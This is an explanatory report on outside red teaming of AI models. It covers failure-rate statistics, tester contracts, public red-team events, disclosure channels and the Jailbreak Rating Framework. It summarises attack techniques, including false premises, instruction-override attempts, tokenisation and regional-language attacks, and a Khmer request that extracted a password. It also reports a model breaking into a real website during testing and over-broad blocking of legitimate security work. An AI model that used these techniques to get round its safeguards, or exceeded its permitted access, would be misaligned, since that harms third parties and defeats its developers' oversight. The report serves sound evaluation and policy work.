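For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were any higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

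After 3,000 clean trials the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A failure rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 failures in 10 million similar requests. The tester would need 3 million clean trials to lower the bound to ten failures in 10 million. A clean run on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the test set in Kaur's example, is still consistent with a failure rate of almost 0.6%.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a short testing window limits what testers can rule out. An expert who needs five minutes to run and check each trial and works eight hours a day can complete 288 trials in three days. If no trial turns up a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. In 20 days the expert can complete 1,920 trials, which lowers that limit to about 0.16%. Automated grading is much faster, but someone still has to check that the grader is right, and a long task in which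 the model acts for hours cannot be checked in five minutes.

The calculation assumes independent trials, but red teamers choose each prompt based on the result of the last one and try many versions of the same idea. If 3,000 prompts consist of 30 attack ideas with 100 wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the tester has in effect run 30 trials. The bound is then about 10%, and it applies to attack ideas of that kind, not to requests from ordinary users.

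An adversarial search can also make a model look worse than it is in normal use, because testers pick requests that few users would ever send. But once someone finds a working jailbreak, they can repeat and share it, so a prompt that would almost never turn up by chance may be sent thousands of times the next day. For misuse, reporting how much skill and effort the testers used before they succeeded or gave up is more informative. The 3/*n* bound is better suited to ordinary mistakes, such as wrong doses in a health app, provided the test requests resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

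### What testers sign

Developers usually give access to non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. The few with early or privileged access mostly got a black-box API, and the developer could strongly influence the timing and scope of their tests and what they published.

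In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements. Under one of them, the tester's results and even the contract terms are OpenAI's confidential information. The tester may use the results in research publications if the use is non-commercial, reveals nothing confidential and has OpenAI's written approval. Outputs from a non-public model are confidential, and "non-public" covers any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. A helpful-only version, which lacks the model's refusals, would normally never be released, so the tester needs permission to publish what it can do.

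Another, looser excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish non-commercial work on the generally available version without approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of their review. But it disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

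METR still thinks this kind of test is worth doing to work out methods before anyone sets up a formal regime. That is reasonable, but a developer's right to block publication can make the published reports misleading as a group, even if the developer changes nothing in them. If a developer approved nine reassuring reports and blocked a worrying tenth, the public would see only the reassuring ones.

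Under another arrangement in early 2026, Anthropic showed METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published its review and promised to update it if changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. Readers could not see everything METR saw, but the promise gave them a way to learn of important differences.

Testers have their own confidentiality rules. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

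Testers also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer. A company that sees them could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would then mean little. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that without protection for evaluators, their independence and results are hard to trust. OpenAI offers some testers "zero data retention", under which it does not store what they send to the model.

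### Money and independence

According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access and free tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. METR is funded by donations, and its policy is to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it could not remove.

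Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, which showed what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, and an evaluator, paid or unpaid, who falls out with one can't easily find another. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and contracts to have standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

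AEF-1, a 2025 standard associated with the AI Evaluator Forum, is meant to settle some terms before negotiations begin. It sets out "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristics being tested. According to a summary by Charnock and colleagues, evaluators should also receive the system prompt, information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. If users will be able to fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well. For substantially novel systems, the standard says at least 20 business days are often necessary.

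Testers and developers can still disagree about what counts as "sufficient" or "relevant" under these conditions. If a developer refuses to meet the standard, the tester can accept less or decline the work. Developers would be more likely to meet the standard if most evaluators refused to work below it, because developers want to name outside testers in their system cards.

### Testers without a contract

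Anyone can test a model after release, but a researcher who tries to bypass its safeguards may break the terms of service, and the developer might then close the researcher's account or take legal action. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's own terms, not to punish good-faith research of this kind that follows set rules. To be useful, it has to protect against account closures as well as lawsuits, because a researcher without an account can't test the model.

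Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments and developers offer targeted safe harbours to researchers who follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which someone causes real damage and escapes responsibility by calling it research. This matters because testing can harm third parties. During the tests of summer 2026, Irregular's misconfigured environment let an OpenAI model break into a real website. A promise from OpenAI not to sue could not have waived the rights of the website's owner, who was the injured party.

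Researchers also need somewhere to report the flaws they find. Many developers' bug bounties cover only security flaws, and Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends extending them to safety and trustworthiness. It also proposes a central office that would pass each report to every company affected. A jailbreak for one model often works on others, so a researcher who warns only one developer before publishing may expose others that have had no chance to respond.

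### Why developers hold back, and what can be done

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Someone with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack, and so could a thief who got into an evaluator's systems. Testers who work for several companies might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Preparing and supervising access also takes time from security staff, who are busiest just before a launch. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts the security risks into seven categories, including model theft, accidental exposure and access that continues after the test should have ended. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts, some of them from AI companies.

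Tests can also go wrong without bad intent. In the July 2026 test that exceeded its limits, UK AISI had switched off OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks to measure what the model could do. It counted 19 events, most involving another lab's models, and contained the activity about an hour after detecting it. OpenAI's review of its testing terms also covers requests for internet access and lowered safeguards, so testers may face stricter conditions.

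Several methods can give testers more without giving them the model itself:

- **Structured access.** The tester asks for something specific, such as the activations for a certain prompt. The developer's server computes them and sends back only the result, so the weights never leave. The results can still reveal something about the model, so the developer may also need to limit and log the requests.
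- **Secure enclaves.** The model and the tests run together in an isolated part of a computer. Neither the developer nor the evaluator has to show the other its secrets, and they receive only the outputs they agreed on. Charnock and colleagues note that current versions need everyone to be online at the same time.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** A developer uses cryptography to prove a statement, such as that a certain score came from a certain model, without revealing the model. These proofs are still too inefficient for routine use on very large models.
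- **On-site work.** A few named testers read sensitive files in the developer's office, under a strict agreement, and report conclusions to the rest of their team. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI model could summarise material too sensitive to share.

Simpler controls also help. A developer can give each tester an account that expires on a set date, limit access to the files the work requires, and log the tester's activity. Hurel and colleagues assign some of these duties to developers, some to evaluators and some to both. A standard contract and a single contact person at the company would reduce the work for staff.

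These methods address the concern about white-box access better than they explain why testing periods are short. Extending a black-box test from five days to 20 reveals no new kind of secret, although it gives an intruder more time. The main drawbacks for the developer are the extra staff attention and possibly a later launch.

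## Taking part as a member of the public or an affected community

Members of the public rarely negotiate access agreements with AI developers. Those who join a red-team exercise usually spend a few hours in a chat window, working on tasks that someone else has written. According to *Reality Check* (2025), they need no skill in adversarial testing because they contribute knowledge of everyday life. They can find failures in ordinary use, or in a particular language or culture, that experts might not anticipate.

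This could mean that people from an affected group are better at recognising a harmful answer, or that they are better at getting a model to produce one. The evidence for better recognition is stronger.

### Do affected people judge answers differently?

The most direct test is Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), in which 225 people held 8,360 conversations in English with a chatbot, trying to make it break rules in a content policy. In some conversations, they tried to elicit hate speech or stereotypes about a particular race, gender or combination of the two. Members of the targeted group alone rated 59% of those conversations, outsiders alone rated 24%, and both rated the other 17%.

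Members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases. For outsiders, the paper gives 30% in the text and 39% in a table, and the table is closer to the separate figures for each rule. On hate speech, members found a violation in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%, a statistically significant difference. On stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few conversations had raters from both groups, so the comparison is mostly between ratings of different conversations. It only tentatively suggests that members are more likely than outsiders to find hate speech violations.

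The raters' written reasons help explain the gap. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Raters outside the group more often cited a refusal or disclaimer when they rated a conversation safe.

Weidinger and colleagues also assigned about half the attacks on each group to members of that group. They found no significant difference in how often members and non-members succeeded.

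Studies of AI-generated images agree with the hate-speech result, but the differences are small. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), the probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. For Black and White raters it was 0.57. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also reports higher average scores from women, and suggests that women and non-White raters may be more sensitive to harm in the kinds of images that more often depict them.

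Gaps of this size barely move an average, but a majority vote can hide them completely, because four raters from outside the targeted group can always outvote a fifth from within it. Weidinger and colleagues instead kept every rating and brought in a third rater to weigh both arguments when the first two disagreed strongly.

### When the targets of a stereotype do the testing

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in South Korea to get chatbots to express prejudice against people like them. All were students or graduates of universities outside Seoul, which many Koreans regard as inferior and call *jibangdae*, a derogatory name. After 20 minutes of training, each participant spent up to 45 minutes attacking a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT.

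The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Many of their prompts drew on personal experience. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area only wanted tutors from prestigious universities. The tutor asked ChatGPT to play a parent who interviews a *jibangdae* graduate and then gossips about the interview with a friend. ChatGPT added insults of its own, including that the graduate looked shabby and lacked confidence.

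Much of what participants flagged was subtler than that, including two behaviours that a filter for insults would probably miss. The most common harmful behaviour, which they recorded 35 times, was assuming that regional graduates were inferior. In 27 cases, the chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it.

Participants believed that outsiders could not have asked such pointed questions. The study can't confirm this because it had no outsiders for comparison and participants judged their own success. The DeepMind result is evidence against insiders succeeding more often, although they might still find different harms at the same rate.

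The psychological harms are clearer. Distress and negative feelings both rose during the session, with large effect sizes of about 1. Participants also became more conscious of stigma. Their regard for their group fell, but the drop only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049). Their personal self-esteem did not change measurably. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Another participant explained why the insults were hard to dismiss: "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me."

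Failed attacks could also upset participants. Some took comfort when the chatbot refused to insult them, but one whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having tried to make it call *jibangdae* students inferior.

Even so, most participants looked back on the session positively and were willing to take part again, and 14 said that 45 minutes was too short. In interviews they described pride in their skill, a better understanding of how easily users can steer a chatbot, and a sense that they were protecting others, but the questionnaire showed no rise in positive feelings. The study had no control group, so we can't tell whether the distress came from attacks on the participants' own identity or from unpleasant content in general. There was also no later follow-up to show how long the distress lasted.

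### Public events since 2023

The White House backed the public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON 31 in August 2023. A White House account, Mislove's (2023) *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called it the first of its kind. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 2,244 people and 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations as successes, and graders accepted 2,702, or 42% (the slides print 45.39%, which does not match their totals). The organisers also brought in people who tend to get new technology late, including 220 community college students, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*.

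The results came out in April 2024. The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* (2024) reported that 76% of submissions aimed at producing faulty maths succeeded, as did 61% of those aimed at false geography, but only 20% of those trying to get a chatbot to excuse human rights violations. Telling the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. Starting from a false premise worked much better. When one contestant asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore.

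OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' conclusion that the most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from ordinary prompting. This is good evidence that lay testers can find real flaws, since anyone can ask a question based on a mistaken belief.

The crowd still did not behave like ordinary users. The puzzle of extracting a hidden credit card number drew 2,350 conversations, while false information about citizens' rights drew 275. Weidinger and colleagues compared a sample of the DEF CON conversations with conversations that users of another chatbot had flagged as bad. About 30% of the users' flagged conversations fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with 0.4% of the DEF CON sample.

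The data also did not identify which company's model gave which answer, so readers could learn about the weaknesses of chatbots in general but could not press a particular developer to fix its model.

Later exercises varied in how open they were and in what participants were asked to find. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes DEF CON's 2024 event, where participants were asked to find flaws missing from a model's documentation. The table compares DEF CON 31 with four other exercises.

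| Exercise | Who took part | What they looked for |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 31, August 2023 | 2,244 conference visitors and guests | Failures in 21 set challenges |
| US standards institute (NIST) pilot, autumn 2024 | 457 enrolled; open to any US resident aged 18 or over | Harmful food advice, bad travel plans, film and TV spoilers |
| CAMLIS security conference, October 2024 | A team drawn from the pilot's 30 top scorers | Six kinds of risk in office software |
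| Singapore, late 2024 | 54 experts in person, 308 people online | Cultural bias, in English and regional languages |
| Singapore, January 2026 | More than 80 invited testers from 14 countries | Leaks of protected data, in English and regional languages |

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the three exercises of 2024 and argues that other countries could copy the model. The paper gives no numerical results to support its claim that such exercises produce meaningful findings. Several of its authors work for Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that helped run all three exercises.

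Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran the 2024 red teaming exercise with partner institutes in nine countries, and the Singapore reports include results. Before testing began, experts from each country named their country's main concerns about bias. India added caste to the shared list and South Korea added physical appearance, so these testers had some say in what counted as harm.

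According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), graders accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 responses that the in-person testers submitted as successful, and 86% of the successful ones took a single prompt. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well. Regional languages accounted for 69% of successes, though this partly reflects how well the testers spoke each language.

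The 2026 exercise was smaller and by invitation, but its testers included linguists and sociologists as well as security specialists. In IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), attacks that exploited how a model splits text into tokens succeeded in 22% of English attempts and 53% of regional-language attempts. Attacks that relied on politeness or cultural authority succeeded more often in English (38%) than in regional languages (26%).

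One Cambodian team got a password from an app by saying in Khmer that they were learning the language and asking for the word that solved the level. An English request for hints had failed, but it was worded differently, so language alone may not explain the difference. Vietnamese testers found that prompts that worked in their own language did not produce comparable results on apps in other languages, such as Malay, so a developer can't assume that one multilingual team has covered a whole region.

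Instructions can still affect the results of a red-teaming exercise when it is opened to more people. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, ran 22,500 attacks with 45 sets of instructions. More attacks succeeded when the instructions included examples, and fewer succeeded when they spelled out a definition of harm. The attackers were AI models, so people may respond differently, but the result is a good reason for organisers to publish their instructions.

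### Who gets invited, and who benefits

Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed 37 projects that involved outsiders in developing AI and interviewed five researchers. The projects concern participatory AI in general, not red teaming, but organisers of red-team exercises probably face similar obstacles.

Researchers usually initiated recruitment themselves, most often through organisations such as charities and advocacy groups. They tended to invite a system's users or the people who produced its data. People affected indirectly were easier to leave out. For example, the team behind one tool for healthcare workers did not recruit patients. For many projects, the recruitment records were too sparse to show how researchers had found participants.

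All five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts. One left out a relevant group because the extra approvals might have added years to the project. Another approached strangers despite the poor response, because otherwise they would keep talking to the same people with the same interests. Distrust was also an obstacle, since a community may remember what a university did there before.

Critics use the term "participation washing" for projects that benefit the designers at the participants' expense and make undemocratic decisions appear to have consent. Most public red teaming ranks no higher than consultation on Arnstein's ladder. A company can use people's experience of discrimination to improve its product without owing them anything further.

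Defenders can reply that advice without power still changes outcomes. The testers who found DALL-E's "visual synonyms" had no veto, yet OpenAI acted on what they found. Participants can also benefit in other ways, and the interviewed researchers mentioned community partners that received funding or gained standing with governments. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) also describes public exercises as a way to build awareness of how AI systems fail and to put community concerns at the centre.

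The reply is correct, but it does not fully answer the criticism that the company chooses when to listen. It is also hard to check, because participants cannot tell whether their work made a difference unless organisers publish which model failed and what its developer did next.

### Pay, consent and care

Pay varies widely. The top three contestants at DEF CON 31 each won a graphics processor worth $4,500, while Singapore's 2026 exercise offered token prizes. Weidinger and colleagues paid participants at least a local living wage for their time, so that nobody had a reason to rush. The South Korean participants got $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, about $15 to $19 an hour. Kim and colleagues argue that pay should reflect emotional labour and lived expertise as well as time. One researcher in the recruitment review pointed out that when a community organisation finds the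 participants, its staff need to be paid for that work too.

People need to know what they may read before they can give meaningful consent. The South Korean team warned of offensive content in its advertisement, explained the risk again just before the session, and promised full pay to anyone who stopped early. It also screened applicants for signs of trauma and turned away seven, giving them information about counselling. During the session, researchers with training in counselling watched for distress. Afterwards, the team gave participants a break with a breathing exercise, a debriefing and details of free counselling.

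Distress still rose sharply, so a warning and a helpline are unlikely to be enough. The study didn't test the safeguards separately, so it can't show which of them helped. Screening may also exclude the people a stereotype has hurt most, and the exercise would then lose some of the knowledge it is meant to gather.

Kim and colleagues suggest teaching participants beforehand that a chatbot's confident tone is not evidence that its answers are true. They also suggest counting a good answer from the model as an achievement, so that testers do not succeed only when it insults them. For people who do this work regularly, they recommend the kind of long-term support that content moderators need.

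Automation could spare people some of the exposure. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Suh (2025) acknowledges the risk of secondary trauma but argues that automated testing still needs human oversight. It would be sensible for software to generate and repeat the attacks, and for affected people to judge a limited number of doubtful answers. This fits the evidence from DeepMind that members of a targeted group differed from outsiders when judging answers but not when attacking the model.

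### Finding failures and setting the rules

Red teamers report violations of rules that someone else has usually written. In the DeepMind study, raters disagreed about whether a fictional story that contained stereotypes counted as a violation. A third rater could settle the score for that conversation, but could not decide what the policy should say about fiction. One South Korean participant complained that the chatbot's safe answers were repetitive and wanted it to give more varied reasons not to discriminate. A form for reporting failures has no obvious place for this kind of proposal about how the model should behave.

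In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles and compared it with one trained on principles written by its own staff. It was under no obligation to use the public's principles in a product, and it chose which to adopt. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had drawn on this research to add a principle about respecting disability rights.

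In 2023, OpenAI awarded democratic-input grants of $100,000 each to ten teams to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. OpenAI said at the start that it did not intend the experiments to bind its decisions, at least for now.

OpenAI has also asked professionals to draft rules. From January to April 2024 it held 19 online workshops with nine mental-health experts, who sorted example questions from users, proposed rules for the model's answers and voted on them. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (*PolicyPad*, 2026) helped run the workshops and then built PolicyPad, a shared editor in which people can draft a rule and immediately see how a model behaves under it. In a trial with 22 experts in mental health and law, groups produced more novel rules with the tool than with a simpler set-up. The new ideas included more specific guidance on when a model should defer to a human expert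 and what it should ask early in a conversation.

Feng and colleagues do not describe any obligation for OpenAI to adopt the experts' rules. OpenAI and its data partners recruited and paid the workshop experts, and OpenAI or its collaborators set the agendas. To qualify, experts needed advanced study and at least two years of work with clients, so the workshops gave clinicians, but not patients, a say in how a model should answer people in distress.

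## How a finding becomes a change to the model

In 2025, 16 researchers with PhDs relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attack attempts against ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. According to VentureBeat, 16 of the attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and the company's engineers used the findings to write fixes before launch. OpenAI set the thresholds, so the testers did not decide which of their findings counted as serious. The other 94 attempts may have failed or exposed only minor problems.

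A finding depends on several more decisions before anything changes, and the developer makes most of them.

| Step | Who decides | How a finding can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The tester decides whether to send it, and the developer whether anyone reads it | The developer has no channel for it, or the tester won't sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Reproduction | The developer's staff | They can't repeat the failure, or they try it on a newer version |
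| Comparison with policy | The developer | No rule covers the behaviour and nobody writes one |
| Severity rating | Usually the developer, on its own scale | The score is too low to require action |
| Mitigation | The developer | The fix blocks only the example in the report |
| Retest | The developer grants access; the tester, if invited, runs the test | The model launches first, or the tester can't check the final version |
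| Automated test | The developer | Nobody adds the finding to the tests for the next model |

### Getting a report to the right people

Testers who work under an agreement usually have direct contact with the company. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes roughly weekly meetings between UK AISI and the company's technical teams from May to August 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes daily communication with government testers during critical phases.

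People without an agreement have a much harder time reporting what they find. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). In October 2025, Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak in a model from xAI, now SpaceXAI, and emailed the address the company gives for such problems, with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

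Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products, which give users no way to describe a jailbreak method and no assurance that anyone will act. Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. They suspect that fear of lawsuits also plays a part, since a record of a reported flaw could later help someone prove negligence. If they are right, a company might prefer not to acknowledge a report.

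Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests unreleased models for several developers, and so has direct experience of the problem and an interest in better channels. Even FAR.AI finds that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set the timetable for fixes themselves, and don't guarantee that they will act.

After the dispute over a jailbreak of its Fable 5 model in summer 2026, Anthropic began accepting reports of cyber jailbreaks in that model from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can tell other affected companies and can publish once they have agreed on timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for these reports. Its programme for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons remains much more restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, not the size of the risk.

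### Repeating the failure

The developer's staff next try to reproduce the failure. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a few unsuccessful tries are only weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. If an attack works once in 20 attempts, staff who try it ten times have a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing it work. They would need about 60 tries without a success to say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below one in 20 (the 3/*n* rule).

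The Frontier Model Forum says outsiders have similar trouble repeating a developer's own tests. They may need a nearly identical version of the model as well as the exact prompts and scoring rules, and small changes in wording or settings can alter the result. A tester who sends a screenshot and a summary gives the developer much less information than one who sends the full conversation, the version name and the number of attempts.

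Models also change while people test them. If a tester attacked an August snapshot and the September version refuses the same prompt, the developer may close the report. The refusal could mean that the flaw is gone, or only that this wording no longer works. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a red team's findings may understate the risks of an updated model. The developer should therefore try variations on the newer version before closing the report, ideally with help from the tester who found the flaw.

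### When no rule covers the finding

After a campaign, OpenAI checks whether its existing policies cover each example and, if so, whether the model broke them. If no policy applies, it has to write a new one or change its description of how the model should behave before the finding can lead to a change in the model.

GPT-4o's voice imitation in 2024 shows how an unexpected finding can get through this step. Copying the user's voice raised a risk of fraud and impersonation, but it was also a product fault, because OpenAI wanted the assistant to use only a few preset voices. Those voices gave the company a standard to measure against, and it built mitigations and a test that detects when the model's voice departs from the preset one.

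Other complaints can't be judged against such a standard. The South Korean participant who wanted a chatbot to give more varied reasons against discrimination was asking for better behaviour, not reporting a broken rule. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company can disagree about what is acceptable, and they say that OpenAI considers such results carefully. But only the company can decide whether to change the policy.

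### Deciding how serious it is

Severity is easy to misjudge, even for the people who find a flaw. In July 2025 the US testing centre, CAISI, looked for security problems in ChatGPT Agent and found two new vulnerabilities. Its experts first thought that attackers couldn't use them, but after further analysis they built an attack that succeeded about half the time. According to OpenAI, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed both vulnerabilities within one business day of the report. If CAISI had stopped at its first assessment, they would probably have been treated as a low priority.

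A developer also has a reason to rate findings low, since it likes to announce that its model withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade jailbreaks on unpublished scales that differ between companies. They want published scales, an appeal to an independent expert, and management sign-off whenever the company overrules that expert.

### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

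In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released a draft of the Jailbreak Rating Framework, a common scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four components, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes. The last column of the table gives scores for an invented case.

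| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could already do this with existing models or tools | The model performs about as well as one with no safeguards | 3 |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort | 0 |
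| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 0 |

In the hypothetical case, a tester under contract finds a jailbreak that disables a model's safeguards against two unrelated kinds of cyberattack. An expert has to guide every attempt, and the tester needed privileged access to find the method. The jailbreak therefore gets the highest possible scores on the two components that measure severity and the lowest on the two that measure likelihood.

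The framework combines the scores into a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how low or high the rating can go. In this case it is 3, which limits how far the two zeros can lower the rating. If capability gain were 0, high scores on the other three components could not make the jailbreak a serious one. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic would score 0 for capability gain unless the model did this better than the services criminals can already buy. The forum says that a score of 0 doesn't mean the finding is harmless, only that the developer should deal with it under its usual policies and security ratings.

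This rule makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it has the awkward consequence that a jailbreak's score can fall as other tools improve. The baseline for capability gain is whatever those tools can do at the time. In July 2026, Anthropic illustrated the same idea in an earlier draft scale of its own, using Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every security scanner can find the flaw.

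Under a moving baseline, one company's weak safeguards could lower the score of a jailbreak in another company's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison that FAR.AI published in July 2026, found that an attack that drew harmful information out of Grok 4.5 in every area tested cost $58 to develop. Some of the jailbreaks used building blocks that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. The testers found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. If a poorly defended model can do the same work as a well-defended one, jailbreaking the well-defended model gives an attacker little new. The low score would be accurate, but it would give the better-defended company less reason to fix the flaw.

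The score for ease of discovery can also become outdated quickly. Outside testers with the deepest access will often find things that ordinary attackers would struggle to find, so their reports will score low on this component. OpenAI made a similar point about UK AISI's work in 2025, when the institute could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors and worked with account bans switched off. But if someone posts a jailbreak method online, its score goes from 0 to 3 without any change in the model, so a developer that rates a jailbreak only once may be relying on an outdated score.

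An industry body wrote the scale, but anyone can comment on it until December 21, 2026. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the forum plans to test this first version against different jailbreaks and refine it. The forum advises against relying on it before then. The scale is very similar to a July draft that Anthropic developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, although Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that Anthropic had helped to write the new one. The July draft has a useful protection against understatement because reviewers may raise a jailbreak's calculated level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. The company's own staff could still understate the scores used in the calculation.

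A common scale would at least let a tester dispute a rating using criteria both sides know. It would not help testers who find invented medical references or insults aimed at a particular group, because the framework rates only cyber jailbreaks.

### Choosing a fix

Many fixes leave the model unchanged. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in 2025. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to further training of its classifiers, the separate models that screen requests and answers. One set of flaws in the product's configuration let harmful content through without triggering moderation, so retraining the main model would not have been the obvious fix.

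The easiest fix is to block the exact example in the report, but an attacker may need only a small variation to get around it. In 2022, testers of the image generator DALL-E 2 reported a category of requests, "visual synonyms", rather than a single bad image, which gave OpenAI a better target when it strengthened the model's defences. Anthropic describes making a more extensive change in 2025, when it restructured its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak that its classifiers did not detect. The restructuring addressed the underlying type of weakness. Anthropic reports that it patched some of the testers' other findings individually.

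A broader fix can also block legitimate requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless cybersecurity requests that it blocks in case some are dangerous. A security worker doing legitimate work may therefore be refused. Red-team reports rarely contain evidence of such refusals, because testers mostly record what got through the safeguards rather than what was wrongly blocked. A developer needs a second set of tests, using ordinary requests, to tell whether a fix is too broad.

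### Checking that the fix works

The best-documented retests took place in 2025, when UK AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. OpenAI also built special test configurations in response to what UK AISI found. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak that got past the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker before the jailbreak was ready. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the protections substantially stronger.

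Most of this evidence comes from the companies. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that it works with both firms to find and fix vulnerabilities, but leaves the details to their posts. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, also credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements and refers to the same posts. The government testers support the claim that their findings led to fixes, but they give outsiders little basis for judging how well each fix worked.

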